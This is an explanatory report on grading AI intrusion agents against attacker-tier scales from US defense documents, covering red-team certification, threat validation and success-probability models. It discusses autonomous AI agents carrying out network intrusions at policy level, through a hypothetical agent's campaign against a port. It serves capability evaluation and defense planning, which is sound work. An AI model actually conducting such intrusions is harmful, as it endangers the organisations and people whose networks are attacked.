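# Grading AI intrusion agents against tiers of human attackers

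## What it means to grade an attacker by tier

An attacker tier is one level of a scale that ranks the people and organisations that might break into a computer system. The scales differ in detail, but each uses some mix of skill, tools, money, access and organisation. People who run attack tools written by others sit near the bottom, and states that can plant a flaw in a component before the buyer receives it sit at the top. Planners in the US Defense Department use tiers to decide how much protection a weapon or network needs and how hard testers should attack it. Several recent proposals place AI systems on similar scales by naming the human attacker that each system matches.

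Recent documents often call the Department of Defense the Department of War. An executive order made this a secondary title for use in correspondence, ceremonies and non-statutory documents (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War*, 2025). The House passed a bill in July that would make the name official (AP, *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual defense bill*, 2026). The department's guide to "cyber table top" exercises, issued in March, uses the new name "where able" but still cites instructions numbered under the old one (Department of War, 2026).

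### Red teams, ranges and agents

A red team is a group that has permission to attack a system as an adversary would, to show its owners how well the system and its defenders hold up. With an admiral's consent, for example, a red team might send a ship's crew emails that seem to come from a parts supplier, and see how far into the ship's network the replies let it get. The department's Instruction 8585.01, as reported by the news site ExecutiveGov, defines a red team as a multidisciplinary group that emulates a potential adversary's attack capabilities against a particular mission or capability. A red team that plays a given attacker has to stay within what that attacker could do, unlike a tester who only wants to find holes and can use any trick that works.

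Testers call an attack threat-representative when its methods, tools and aims match those that intelligence analysts attribute to a real adversary. If a foreign navy's hackers are known to get in with stolen contractor passwords and then stay hidden for months, a test that starts with an easily detected scan of every machine does not represent them, however much damage it does.

An intrusion agent is an AI model with tools (such as a command line and a network scanner) that plans and carries out a network attack with little or no human help. For example, someone might give it the address of a company's web server and tell it to fetch the payroll file, leaving it to work out the steps. A chatbot that only explains how such an attack works is not an intrusion agent.

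Evaluators mostly test these agents in two kinds of artificial setting, capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle that the attacker solves by retrieving a hidden string, for example from a file behind a small website's faulty login form. A cyber range is a closed network built for attack and defense exercises. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a paper on common danger thresholds for AI companies, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a 32-step range that imitates a corporate network as their main indicator of AI attack capability. They rate a well-known set of capture-the-flag tasks as only partly relevant to risk, because each task stands alone, whereas an attack has phases that build on each other.

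### Why defenders sort attackers

The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, wrote in its 2013 report *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* that protecting every system to the highest level is "unaffordable for the nation". The report sorts attackers into six tiers, from those who exploit known flaws to states that create new ones, and recommends a different policy for each pair of tiers. Good defenses, properly run, can hold off the bottom two. Against the middle two, owners need to defend known vulnerabilities and also plan how to limit the consequences of a break-in. The board saw no way to defend fully against the top two and wanted to rely partly on deterrence.

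The policy affects procurement. As an illustration, the board suggested that the military might choose 20 aircraft by tail number from a fleet of hundreds, keep them separate from the general-purpose force, and harden only those against a top-tier attack. The rest of the fleet would get less protection, and everyone would know in advance which planes to count on.

For an individual system the choice of tier is one step in a longer procedure. SIGNAL's *Chasing a Moving Cyber Target*, a magazine account of the department's approach, lists five steps:

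1. Select the system's mission type, from something like accounting at the low end to strategic nuclear forces at the high end.
2. Select the tier of adversary that the system should expect to face.
3. Rate how far the system depends on cyberspace.
4. Rate how bad its compromise or loss would be.
5. From these, determine a risk category.

The category then guides how strong the protections must be. An accounting program and a missile submarine go through the same five steps but end up with very different requirements. Public advisories have made step two more concrete. Before American agencies began to name Russia and China openly, "we had to wink", one department analyst told SIGNAL. Designers can now build protections against the known methods of a particular service.

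The tier also determines which kind of attacker the red team should imitate. In its test procedures, DOT&E (2014), the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, describes an "adversarial assessment" in which a unit tries to do its mission with the new system while withstanding "validated and representative cyber threat activity". A red team imitating a low tier in such a test should avoid its most advanced techniques, since succeeding with them would reveal little about how the unit would fare against petty criminals. If the tier is high, the team may not be skilled enough to imitate it.

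Something similar happens in a cyber table top, which is held before there is any hardware to attack. In the Department of War's description, one group plans a military operation, an opposing group plans cyberattacks to disrupt it, and a leadership group runs the exercise. The planners need a threat assessment, but the process has no steps for producing one, so they have to develop it with the system's engineers alongside the exercise.

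### The tier as input and the tier as result

The planner chooses the attacker's tier before each of these tests, which measure the system rather than the red team's skill. If the ship cannot complete its mission, the finding is about the ship and its crew.

AI evaluation reverses this arrangement by measuring the attacker instead of the defence. The evaluator fixes the puzzles or the network, runs the agent against them, and assigns it a tier based on the result. That tier is reliable only if the evaluator already knows how hard the puzzles or network are to break.

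To match an agent to a tier with confidence, an evaluator needs to know how human attackers of each tier would do on the same tasks. Without that comparison, the evaluator can report that an agent got through 20 steps of a network, but has no grounds for calling this the work of a criminal crew or of a state. The Defense Science Board observed that higher-tier attackers usually try lower-tier exploits first and hold back their most advanced capabilities. An intrusion by simple means therefore puts only a lower bound on the intruder's tier. Similarly, success on an easy range puts only a lower bound on an agent's tier, because the agent may never need to do anything difficult.

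The definition of a human tier usually includes a financial budget, whereas an AI model's performance depends on how much computation the evaluator pays for. Anterola and colleagues propose that any test threshold specify both the software around the model and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), which they would set at 100 million. Otherwise a model might fail the test on one budget and pass on a larger one, and two laboratories could in good faith give the same agent different grades.

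Some existing scales already treat the tier as a result, but they grade a person using AI rather than the AI alone. The *attack navigator*, from the AI developer Anthropic, scores people who misuse the company's models from 0 to 100. The score combines the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. The company then sorts the totals into tiers of risk from low to critical. The five attacker tiers in Anterola and colleagues' paper also describe human users of AI. The paper adapts them from a scale by the research institute RAND and warns against equating the two. RAND's classes describe groups that want to steal trained models from AI companies, while the paper's tiers describe people who use AI tools to attack third parties, so the resources and capabilities in each tier had to be redefined. Grading an agent by itself is a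 bigger change than this move from one set of human attackers to another.

Grading an agent by tier matters because defenders use tiers to plan. In the Defense Science Board's scheme, deterrence works at the top because only a few states can operate there and they have much to lose. Terrorist groups and lone attackers will not always be deterred, so the board, which expected to find them in the low and middle tiers, wanted defenses against those tiers. The plan assumes that only organisations with something at stake have high capability. An agent that anyone could rent and that performed like a high-tier attacker would undermine that assumption. The planner who had picked a low tier for the accounting system in step two would have to pick again. Whether an agent's grade justifies this depends on what people mean when they call the agent equal to an attacker of some tier.

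### Three meanings of "equal"

The weakest reading of a tier grade is a task match, meaning that the agent solves the tasks that people in that tier can solve. A campaign match is a much larger claim, that the agent could carry out the same whole operations as an organisation in that tier. Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than without it.

An invented agent, Heron, shows how the first can be true and the second false. Suppose one tier of a scale describes a professional extortion crew. Testers give Heron 40 puzzles of the kind the crew's members deal with, such as finding the flaw in a web application or turning an ordinary user's account into an administrator's. People of the crew's calibre solve 36 on average, and so does Heron, so the task match holds on these puzzles.

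Heron's score of 36 out of 40 was genuine, but it cannot do what the crew does. Over five months, the crew breaks into a port operator. It rents servers under false names, writes to a crane technician and waits nine days for his answer. When the port's security staff close one way in, it switches to another. It spots a decoy machine and leaves it alone, and it has to collect a ransom without getting caught. Given the same job, Heron does well for an afternoon, then tries a stolen password that the port has already cancelled and sets off an alarm. It has no second way in, so it never gets as far as the ransom.

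Some of this gap is arithmetic. Anterola and colleagues model an attack with successive phases as a chain in which every phase has to succeed:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of getting through a phase given that all the earlier ones went well. Suppose the port operation has 20 phases and Heron clears each with probability 0.9, its success rate on the puzzles. Its chance of finishing is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For getting into the network in the first place, where either of two routes will do, the paper uses a different formula:

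P(entry) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The same calculation applies to any attacker who gets a second try. If the crew is no better than Heron at any single phase but can recover from one failure in each, its chance per phase rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, and its chance of finishing rises to about 82%. Real second tries help less, because the first failure may alert the defenders. Even so, two attackers with identical puzzle scores can have very different chances of finishing a whole campaign. Puzzles also start from a clean state, while the later phases of an intrusion start from whatever mess the earlier ones left, so even 0.9 overstates Heron's chance per phase.

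How much a low completion rate matters depends on the campaign. A thief who will rob any company can run Heron against a thousand of them and profit from the 12% of attacks it completes. But a 12% completion rate is too low for a state that needs to close a particular port on a particular day.

Human red teams raise the same difficulty. The Defense Science Board noted that a few clever people with a few days and publicly available tools could badly disrupt military exercises, and asked its readers to imagine an adversary with large amounts of people, time and money. The two differed in resources as well as skill. A range is closer to a campaign than puzzles are, since its steps depend on each other, but Anterola and colleagues say their range gives no direct estimate of success in real cybercrime. For one thing, it gives every attacker the same fixed way in.

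Either kind of match can be a poor guide to uplift. Heron might let a student with no training do things he could not have attempted alone, save the extortion crew some hours a week, and give a large intelligence service almost nothing. Anyone claiming uplift therefore needs to specify who is using the agent. A model that solves no puzzles could still greatly help a crew whose main difficulty is writing convincing Dutch. This is why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack, the stages where AI assistance would be necessary or a significant advantage.

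AI can also give attackers uplift without moving them to a higher tier. In Anterola and colleagues' model, the expected harm from one type of attack is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success, and AI can raise any of these. If a crew uses Heron to attack three times as many ports in the same way as before, the expected harm triples, but the crew's rank on a scale of sophistication stays the same.

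AI companies' own rules reflect this distinction. In the 2025 versions that the paper compares, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is based on how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's thresholds are based on what the model can do, so a model can cross one of OpenAI's thresholds without crossing Google DeepMind's.

The three claims also need different evidence. Showing a task match requires people of known tier to attempt the same tasks as the agent. Showing uplift means comparing people who have the AI with similar people who do not. A campaign match is the hardest to establish, because the evidence has to come from whole operations against defenders who respond, over roughly the time a real organisation would spend. It is also the claim closest to what a planner needs in step two, where the tier stands for an organisation with its money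 and patience. At that step, a single grade may poorly describe an agent with uneven skills.

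## How defense documents define the tiers of attackers

American defense agencies have no single scale for ranking attackers. A planner might use the six tiers that the Defense Science Board drew up in 2013, the levels that the Joint Staff applies to new weapons, or a Homeland Security table that rates an attacker on nine criteria. These scales are mostly similar at the bottom and the top, but they can differ widely in the middle, which includes organised criminals.

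### Six tiers built around software flaws

The Defense Science Board sorted attackers into six tiers by what they can do with vulnerabilities. The bottom two tiers use vulnerabilities that are already public, the middle two discover new ones, and the top two create them in otherwise well-protected systems.

A Tier I attacker relies on other people for the malicious code, the means of delivering it and the plan of attack. These are the "script kiddies", who in the board's view want to brag about an attack as much as do damage with it. Tier II attackers have more experience and can write their own tools, but only for publicly known flaws. They tend to be after something specific, such as a company's financial data. In the board's email examples, malicious code from a stranger is Tier I, and an infected attachment that seems to come from someone the victim knows is Tier II. Ready-made kits for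 attacks at this level sold for $40 to $4,000, and the board thought that such tools let almost anyone exploit a known flaw that the owner had not fixed.

Tier III attackers find flaws themselves. They are good at installing rootkits, programs that hide inside an operating system and intercept its normal workings. They target executives and other key people to steal data they can sell to other criminals. Tier IV attackers do similar work in larger, well-funded teams, which may belong to a state or a criminal organisation. The board placed the Flame virus in Tier IV because software that complex had probably taken a professional team to write. It gave the same grade to the malware that compromised classified American networks in 2008, which had arrived on an infected flash drive.

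A Tier V state tampers with commercial products during design, manufacture or shipping, so customers receive them with the flaw already in place. Tier VI states also use the rest of their government's capabilities, including spies who bribe and blackmail, and people who can get physically close to a machine. The board drew its tiers as a pyramid and gave each a nominal investment, the amount an attacker would have to spend to attack at that level. It said the top two tiers take billions of dollars and years of work, and thought only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, could operate there.

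The board's main example of the top tier is a Soviet operation the Americans called GUNMAN. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen bugged IBM typewriters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. Soviet engineers had replaced a support bar in each with one that looked identical and transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The bar contained circuits of a kind National Security Agency engineers had never seen, and it sent data in short bursts designed to defeat American detection equipment.

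Besides their engineering, the Soviets had free access to the shipments at customs, where they could insert the devices. They had also planted microphones for so long that the Americans looked only for microphones. The United States found out through a tip from an allied service. Even then, it took about 25 engineers, working six days a week with X-rays, to find the modification, and at first they argued over whether IBM had added the extra circuits itself.

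Tiers V and VI differ mainly in scale. Tier VI methods could be used to get into almost any target given enough time, but each operation is slow and expensive. A Tier VI state has the money, people and equipment to run many at once.

Each step up the board's scale therefore depends on something different. Programming skill separates Tier I from Tier II, and the ability to find new flaws separates Tier II from Tier III. The higher steps depend mostly on the number of people, then on access to manufacturers, then on how many operations a state can run together. Someone who regularly found new flaws but worked alone would stay in Tier III. Puzzle scores measure an AI agent's skill, so they can't show whether it has the organisation that separates Tier IV from Tier III.

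The board graded attackers, but tools and techniques pass between them. It noted that low-tier attackers can use very sophisticated techniques once someone else has developed and exposed them. A state might also hire a middle-tier group as a proxy, which gives the group access to higher-tier capabilities. The most capable attackers can start with simple exploits to hide among the mass of ordinary attacks. Someone who rents an intrusion agent and tells it what to attack fits the definition of Tier I, since the code, the delivery and the plan all come from elsewhere. But if the agent discovers a new flaw on its own, the victim faces what looks like a Tier III attack.

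An attack's method doesn't determine the attacker's tier either. The board listed modified hardware as a Tier V or VI threat, yet it noted that criminals routinely fit altered card readers to cash machines. It also described GUNMAN as high-tier for its day. A technique can drop to a lower tier as it ages, so a grade needs to include the date it was assigned.

### The Joint Staff's levels

The five-step procedure in SIGNAL's account appears in the Joint Staff's *Cyber Survivability Endorsement (CSE) Implementation Guide* (2022). The Joint Staff works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. It took on the job after testers kept finding the same serious flaws in almost every system they examined, which the builders should have fixed long before.

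The first edition of the guide, published in January 2017, had four levels of attacker. Davidson, Pitcher and Correia acknowledged in *New DoD Approach on the Cyber Survivability of Weapon Systems* that many threat models already existed. They had won support from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's intelligence office for declassifying the guide's model. Version 3.0, published in July 2022, has five levels. *DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* (Pitcher, 2023) gives the newer definitions, some of which name real hacking groups.

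| Level | Four-level scale (2017) | Five-level scale (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nascent | Little or no organised capability; knows only what is public about a network | The same, and willing to exploit known flaws |
| 2. Limited | Uses public tools against easily reached, unencrypted networks | Also has customised tools, can exploit unknown flaws and does a little strategic planning |
| 3. Moderate | Uses customised malware, hides its activity better, reaches more isolated networks and briefly disrupts critical infrastructure | Persistent and well resourced, "at nation-state level"; develops its own malware and gets hold of some tools from levels 4 and 5 |
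| 4. Advanced | Runs complex, long-term operations that combine several kinds of intelligence to reach high-value networks | The same, with detailed technical study of the target; examples are Russia's GRU and China's APT-41 |
| 5. Extreme | No such level | Blends into normal traffic with custom tools and stolen accounts; has attacked cloud services and supply chains; the example is Russia's SVR |

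The GRU is Russia's military intelligence service, and the SVR is its foreign intelligence service. Analysts use the name APT-41 for a Chinese group. Pitcher's example of a supply-chain attack is SolarWinds, in which attackers hid malicious code in software that several government agencies used to manage their computers.

The new edition added a level at the top and also redefined the "limited" and "moderate" levels. In 2017, a limited attacker used public tools. By 2022, the term covered attackers who exploit unknown flaws, an ability the Defense Science Board had used to separate its middle tiers from its bottom ones. "Moderate" had described only what an attacker could do, but now it also described what kind of organisation the attacker was. A planner who finds "moderate threat" in an old requirements document has to check which edition the document used.

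The Joint Staff based the 2022 definitions partly on 2021 government advisories about particular Russian and Chinese groups. It also cited GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a report by Congress's auditors that has its own table of adversary tiers. Using real groups makes the levels easier to picture, but it also ties the definitions to what those groups were doing that year. For example, the definition of level 4 includes mass password guessing against cloud services, one of the least subtle ways into an account, apparently because the GRU had been caught doing it. Pitcher wanted new unclassified threat information every year. If the definitions are updated to match it, an attacker could move to a different level even if its abilities and methods stayed the same.

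It is unclear whether guidance from 2025 or 2026 has changed the levels. The Department of War revised its cyber table top guide in October 2025 and again in March 2026. According to its change record, the first revision aligned the guide with a new manual and guidebook on developmental testing, and the second adopted the department's new name. The record lists no change to attacker tiers. The Joint Staff was planning a version 4 of its own guide, mainly to settle on a measurable way of assessing how well a system would survive an attack. The summary of changes in version 3.0 lists AI as a component of the systems to be protected, which planners should consider when they judge a system's dependence on cyberspace.

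### How the level feeds the risk category

The first four steps of the procedure each give the planner a score of up to 5, and the attacker's level is one of them. The simplest way to combine the four is the "high-water mark", which takes the highest:

risk category = max(mission, attacker, dependence, impact)

The guide's sample system scores 3 for mission, 4 for attacker, 4 for dependence and 3 for impact, so it falls in category 4. Lowering the attacker score to 3 would not change the category, because dependence is still 4. Raising the attacker score to 5 would move the system to category 5. Under this rule, a change in the attacker score affects the category only if that score is the highest of the four before or after the change.

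The Joint Staff lists ten protections, which it calls "survivability attributes", such as controlling access, keeping critical functions separate and recovering after an attack. It suggests one to three of them for a category 1 system, five to seven for category 3, and nine or ten for category 5.

Planners can use the high-water mark, poll experts or analyse the system function by function. In one of the guide's examples, an administrative system that depends heavily on cyberspace (a score of 4) but scores 1 on everything else "could" go into category 1, although the high-water mark would put it in category 4. Pitcher's advice on the exercise was to "scrutinize, but don't agonize". Still, the choice of scoring method moves this system by three categories, more than most disagreements about the attacker's level would.

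The high-water mark can also make the attacker in a requirements document more capable than the one the planner chose. For each category, the Joint Staff supplies a paragraph describing the expected attacker and recommends that planners copy it unaltered into a program's first requirements document. The paragraph is the same whichever score produced the category. If a system is in category 4 because of its mission, its document will describe attackers like the GRU, even if the planner expected nobody above level 2.

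If a system's category is lower than the level of the attacker it faces, the requirements document must state that the system's sponsor knows this and accepts the risk. Suppose the planner for a category 1 accounting system decides that it now faces a level 3 attacker because anyone can rent AI agents. The system can keep its current protections, but the sponsor has to accept the risk in writing.

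The attacker's level also depends on the system being defended. The guide defines it as an estimate of the most likely and greatest risk in the place where the system will operate, and notes that the system's mission may automatically decide it. A nuclear command system gets a level 5 attacker because states would want to break into it. At the start of a program, planners usually know only the mission and the attacker, so they base the first risk category on those two scores. Pitcher expected most requirements to fall in the top three of the five levels.

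### Nine ratings in place of one

Homeland Security's test office broke the attacker down further. At a seminar in February 2016, Wells and Hoover (2016), in *Introduction to Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, showed a table with four levels and nine rows. Three rows cover what the attacker knows, three cover its tools and three cover how it operates. In shortened form:

| | Minimal | Limited | Moderate | Advanced |
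|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | | | | |
| General systems | Home equipment; published exploits | Business networks; unknown flaws in less common software | Embedded systems; unknown flaws in common software | Classified systems; unknown flaws in industrial controls |
| Target's network | What an outsider can find | What an ordinary user knows | What an administrator knows | What the administrator of the whole domain knows |
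| Target's operations | What an outsider can find | Specialist literature or some experience | Substantial experience, including work flow | An experienced operator's current knowledge |
| **Tools** | | | | |
| Hardware | Cheap home equipment | Tens of thousands of dollars, or dozens of hours of work | Hundreds of thousands of dollars, or hundreds of hours | Custom-built, for millions of dollars or thousands of hours |
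| Software | Free or cheap | Commercial | Custom, with rootkits | Custom, with malware hidden in firmware |
| Infrastructure | Public access | Direct control of public infrastructure | Covert remote access | Covert access at close range |
| **Operations** | | | | |
| Planning | None | Short-range, on the fly | Organised operations on chosen systems | Several synchronised operations on separate targets |
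| Procedures | No stealth | Gets round common defenses; hides identity | Custom tools for hiding identity | Controls much of the defense; frames others |
| Persistence | Intermittent | Gradual and passive | Repeated active operations | Round the clock |

Wells and Hoover left the attacker's intent out of the table and treated it as a separate part of the threat assessment, where the tester asks whether the attacker wants to block or degrade a mission, alter or steal information, or use one network to reach another. The Defense Science Board had included motives in its tier descriptions, such as bragging in Tier I and selling stolen data in Tier III. Homeland Security's approach is cleaner because a skill rating doesn't have to change when an attacker switches from theft to sabotage.

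The table's origin is uncertain, as Wells and Hoover's slide cites no source for it. The table's three upper levels have the same names as those of the Joint Staff's 2017 scale, which came out eleven months later, so both may derive from an earlier model. But the definitions overlap only loosely, and words like "moderate" and "advanced" are common enough that two offices could have chosen them independently.

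Two of the nine rows describe the attacker's knowledge of one target, measured against what the target's own people know, so an attacker's rating depends on the target. A gang that has spent months studying a port might rate moderate there and minimal at a bank it hasn't studied. A disgruntled administrator with no hacking skill starts high on both rows. An AI agent placed in an unfamiliar test network starts low on them however skilled it is, and its rating may rise as it explores.

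Capture-the-flag results would help a planner fill in the row on general systems and perhaps the one on software, but they would be of almost no use for the rows on planning and persistence. The slide also has no rule for combining its nine rows into one grade.

### What goes into a tier

Set side by side, the scales count different things:

| Component | Defense Science Board | Joint Staff, 2022 | Homeland Security |
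|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Use, discover or create flaws | Quality of tools and techniques | Rows on general systems, software and procedures |
| Money | Nominal investment at every tier, rising to billions | "Well-resourced" from level 3, with no figures | Cost of hardware only |
| Access to suppliers | Defines Tier V | Part of level 5 | No row |
| Spies and physical access | Tier VI | Several intelligence sources combined, at level 4 | Close-range access, under infrastructure |
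| Staff | Teams at Tier IV; many operations at once at Tier VI | "Organised" capability, with no numbers | Hours of work on hardware |
| Persistence | Years of effort in the top two tiers | Level 3 upwards | A row of its own |

Skill is the only component that all three scales describe at every level, and tests of AI agents measure it more directly than the others. The scales often describe little about the other components below the upper levels, and money is the clearest example. The Defense Science Board treated money as a requirement for entering each tier, so an attacker's grade depends partly on its budget. Homeland Security counted only what the attacker spends on hardware, and allowed labour to substitute for cash. An attacker with no money and plenty of time can still rate moderate for money on Homeland Security's scale, although the board's scale might place it lower.

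The extortion crew from the port example shows how these differences affect a grade. Suppose it has nine members. They write their own ransomware, and one of them has found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used remote-access product. They have spent $40,000 on equipment, rent servers under false names, and have stolen a port administrator's password. They have read a good deal about container terminals but have never worked in one.

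On the Defense Science Board's scale, the crew is probably Tier IV because it discovers new flaws and works as an organised team. But nine people is a small team, and the board set no minimum team size, so another planner could argue for Tier III.

The Joint Staff's current scale puts the nine-person crew lower, at the second of five levels. Customised tools and unknown flaws fit that level, and the crew, although persistent, lacks the resources of a state. It might have rated higher in 2017, when customised malware and a short disruption of critical infrastructure were signs of a moderate attacker, the third of four levels. The same crew could therefore have moved down simply because the Joint Staff revised its guide.

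In Homeland Security's table, the crew is moderate in its knowledge of general systems and of the port's network, and in its software, planning and persistence. It is limited in its knowledge of the port's operations, and in its hardware, infrastructure and procedures. Whether the crew as a whole is limited or moderate depends on how the planner combines the rows.

Reporting that an AI agent performs like a "tier 4" attacker is therefore almost meaningless unless the scale is specified. Tier 4 could mean a competent criminal organisation on the board's scale, but it means something like the GRU on the Joint Staff's.

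Now suppose the crew bribes one of the port's shift supervisors, who explains which systems the cranes need to run and when the night shift is short-staffed. In Homeland Security's table, the crew's knowledge of the port's operations rises from limited to advanced. A planner who used the highest of the nine ratings would now rate the whole crew advanced, while one who used the middle rating would leave it at moderate.

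The bribe puts the port in considerably more danger, but it hardly changes the crew's rating on the other two scales. The Defense Science Board lists bribery among Tier VI methods, but Tier VI also requires a state that can run many such operations at once, so the crew stays in the same tier. On the Joint Staff's scale, one informant falls far short of an operation that combines several intelligence sources.

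## How human red teams are certified to play a tier, and how well they do it

The Defense Department certifies its red teams, but its instruction on certification does not mention tiers. When testers plan each test, they decide which attacker the team will play, and they are supposed to check the portrayal against intelligence about the real attacker. The department's test office has reported for years that the teams fall well short of the most capable state attackers.

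### Certification and accreditation

A red team needs approval from two organisations before it can attack across the department's networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies the team, and US Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations, accredits it. An early Department of Defense directive told the NSA to set up a certification program, and the Joint Chiefs issued a manual on the process, CJCSM 6510.03, in February 2013. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the text of Instruction 8585.01, which overrides the manual wherever the two conflict. The process runs roughly as follows:

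1. A military service or defense agency nominates one of its own units.
2. The NSA, consulting Cyber Command, decides whether to accept the request.
3. NSA evaluators assess the team, using a handbook and a set of scoring metrics.
4. The NSA sends Cyber Command a recommendation on accreditation.
5. Cyber Command decides whether to accredit the team.

The department's chief information officer settles any challenge to the outcome. An accredited team still needs permission for each event from the official responsible for the network it will attack.

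The evaluators assess whether the team can emulate cyber adversaries and do so with minimal risk to the department's networks. Much of the instruction concerns that risk. A team on a live network could break systems people depend on, or defenders could mistake it for a real intruder and waste time pursuing it. So Cyber Command sets minimum training standards and oversees how teams develop their tools, and teams must report their activities so that others can distinguish them from real attacks.

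A few "trusted agents" in the target organisation know about the operation. They sign non-disclosure agreements and may not reveal the team's internet addresses or when it is active. Afterwards, the organisation must destroy its lists of those addresses and lift any blocks on them. Otherwise, defenders could catch the team the following year just by recognising its addresses.

A certified team must be able to fill three roles unless the chief information officer grants a waiver:

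- **Tester:** attacks a system that the department is still acquiring, sometimes openly and with its owners' help.
- **Assessor:** attacks a live network while only the trusted agents know what it is doing.
- **Aggressor:** plays the enemy in a military exercise, at a pace that suits the people in training.

The aggressor's role is the closest to playing a tier. Its job is to emulate and, "if possible", replicate the capabilities and methods of a specific attacker. But the instruction doesn't require a team to show that it can replicate an attacker, such as Russia's GRU, before playing it.

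Certification appears to be pass or fail. The NSA's evaluators score teams, and their metrics may separate an excellent team from an adequate one, but the instruction attaches no grade to the certificate and doesn't limit a certified team to playing attackers below some level. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) uses certification as an entry requirement. Contracts with cloud companies must allow independent, threat-representative tests by a "certified and accredited" red team.

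A rating by tier would be useful because teams differ in which attackers they can play. *Red Team Methodology*, a guide from Sandia National Laboratories, recommends choosing a team that can model the adversary the customer is worried about, or pairing two teams if neither can do it alone. It also warns that a team with the knowledge and skill to model an adversary may not use the full range of that adversary's behaviour in a given assessment. To find out, the customer would need a model of the adversary and measurements of what the team did. A tier on the certificate wouldn't solve this problem, since a team capable of playing a state might act only like a petty criminal throughout the test.

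A team's members also change. The instruction requires teams to report significant personnel changes to Cyber Command, and requires the NSA to review its standards every year or as needed. A team could lose its two best operators between reviews and still keep its accreditation.

### Checking the portrayal against the real attacker

Testers use the term "validation" for checking how well a stand-in portrays a threat. *Threat Representation*, general guidance from the test office DOT&E, describes validation as a technical and operational comparison between the attributes of the actual threat and those of its stand-in. The guidance covers torpedoes and surface-to-air missiles as well as computer attacks. For example, testers can compare a drone's speed, height and radar reflection with those of the cruise missile it will stand in for.

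For a cyber test, the Defense Intelligence Agency first profiles foreign attackers and sends its reporting to the heads of the red teams. Test planners pick the threats and attributes likely to matter most to the system. The military service running the test then makes the comparison, which it should finish well before the test starts. DOT&E monitors this work and approves the stand-in through the test plan. The program's master plan for testing must also list any serious limitations caused by an inadequate portrayal and ways to mitigate them.

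An invented comparison shows what such a record might contain. Suppose a red team is to play a foreign navy's hackers in a test of a ship:

| Attribute | Real attacker, according to intelligence | Red team | Difference to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Steals contractors' passwords | Receives a contractor's password from the organisers | Does not have to steal anything |
| Time on the network | Seven months | Ten days | Has to hurry, so is easier to notice |
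| Tools | Custom malware | Modified commercial tools | Defenders may recognise them |
| Knowledge of the ship | Years of collected documents | A two-week briefing | May miss less obvious routes |
| Final effect | Disables navigation in a crisis | Reaches the navigation system and stops | Nobody sees how the crew would cope |

The free password makes the team stronger than the real attacker at the start, but the ten-day limit makes it weaker from then on. An overall rating of "about as capable as the foreign navy" would leave out most of what the comparison found.

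The left-hand column is also harder to fill in for hackers than for missiles. Testers can time a captured missile, but they know a foreign service's hackers mainly from the operations that someone detected. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E reported that assessment teams could not fully emulate advanced adversaries because the intelligence on them was so highly classified. The office has been trying to improve how stand-ins are matched to adversaries. It reported that in fiscal 2025 a group called TETRA arranged a briefing on the available stand-ins so that testers could choose among them with intelligence support.

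### The 2025 guidebook and white cards

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for operational testing treats an advanced threat as the appropriate level for all systems, and test plans must describe the validated threat. The guidebook implements *DoDM 5000.99* (2024), the department's manual on realistically testing how systems survive attack.

This loosens the link between the tier used in design and the tier used in testing. Under the Joint Staff's procedure, planners may decide that an accounting system need only withstand a limited attacker, but its testers would still aim to attack it as an advanced attacker would. A good argument for this is that the real attackers may not be the ones the planners expected. Similarly, under DOT&E's guidance on space systems, a system's lack of protection against a threat is not a valid reason to leave that threat out of the test. But testing every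 system against an advanced attacker also means that red teams must always play the kind of attacker they find hardest to play.

If a team can't complete a step in the time available, the guidebook lets the organisers simulate the access it would have gained. Testers call this a "white card", a notice from the organisers that something has happened, for example that the attackers now hold an administrator's password. In DOT&E's guidance for space systems, white cards are a last resort. Testers should first try the actual threat system, then a realistic stand-in, then an accredited simulation.

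A white card can make the test of a system better while making the result useless as a grade for the attacker. Suppose the team has a 30% chance of getting into the ship's network by itself in ten days, and a 60% chance of reaching the navigation system once it is in. Its chance of doing both is:

0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

If the organisers give the red team access, its chance of reaching the ship's navigation rises to 60%. The ship's owners learn more this way, because an enemy with seven months to work will probably get in eventually, and the owners need to know what happens next. But 60% is more than three times the team's success rate when it has to break in by itself.

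### The gap between red teams and states

DOT&E, which sees more of these teams than most outsiders do, has described a gap between them and advanced attackers in its annual reports for several years. The fiscal 2018 report drew on 50 tests with military commands and services and nearly 70 other events, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Red teams were finding it harder to break in, but DOT&E estimated that defenses were not improving faster than adversaries' capabilities, Edwards (2019) reported in *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture*. DOT&E warned that assessments without a fully representative threat could leave forces unprepared.

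The fullest account is DOT&E's fiscal 2022 chapter, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which is based on 49 assessments. The chapter reported a "large gap" between what advanced attackers can do and what red teams can emulate, and the gap had several causes.

Exercises and tests usually lasted one or two weeks, which gave the teams too little time for slow, stealthy reconnaissance. The office's remedy was "persistent cyber operations", in which a team stays on a network for much longer. Six of the 49 assessments used them. The office had also just reorganised these operations around particular missions, because it had found that planning them by geographical command worked less well.

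The teams also had limited tools and methods, and were short of money to develop or buy better tools. They often had no plan for a coherent campaign from start to finish. Without one, a skilled team might match a state on individual tasks but not across a whole campaign.

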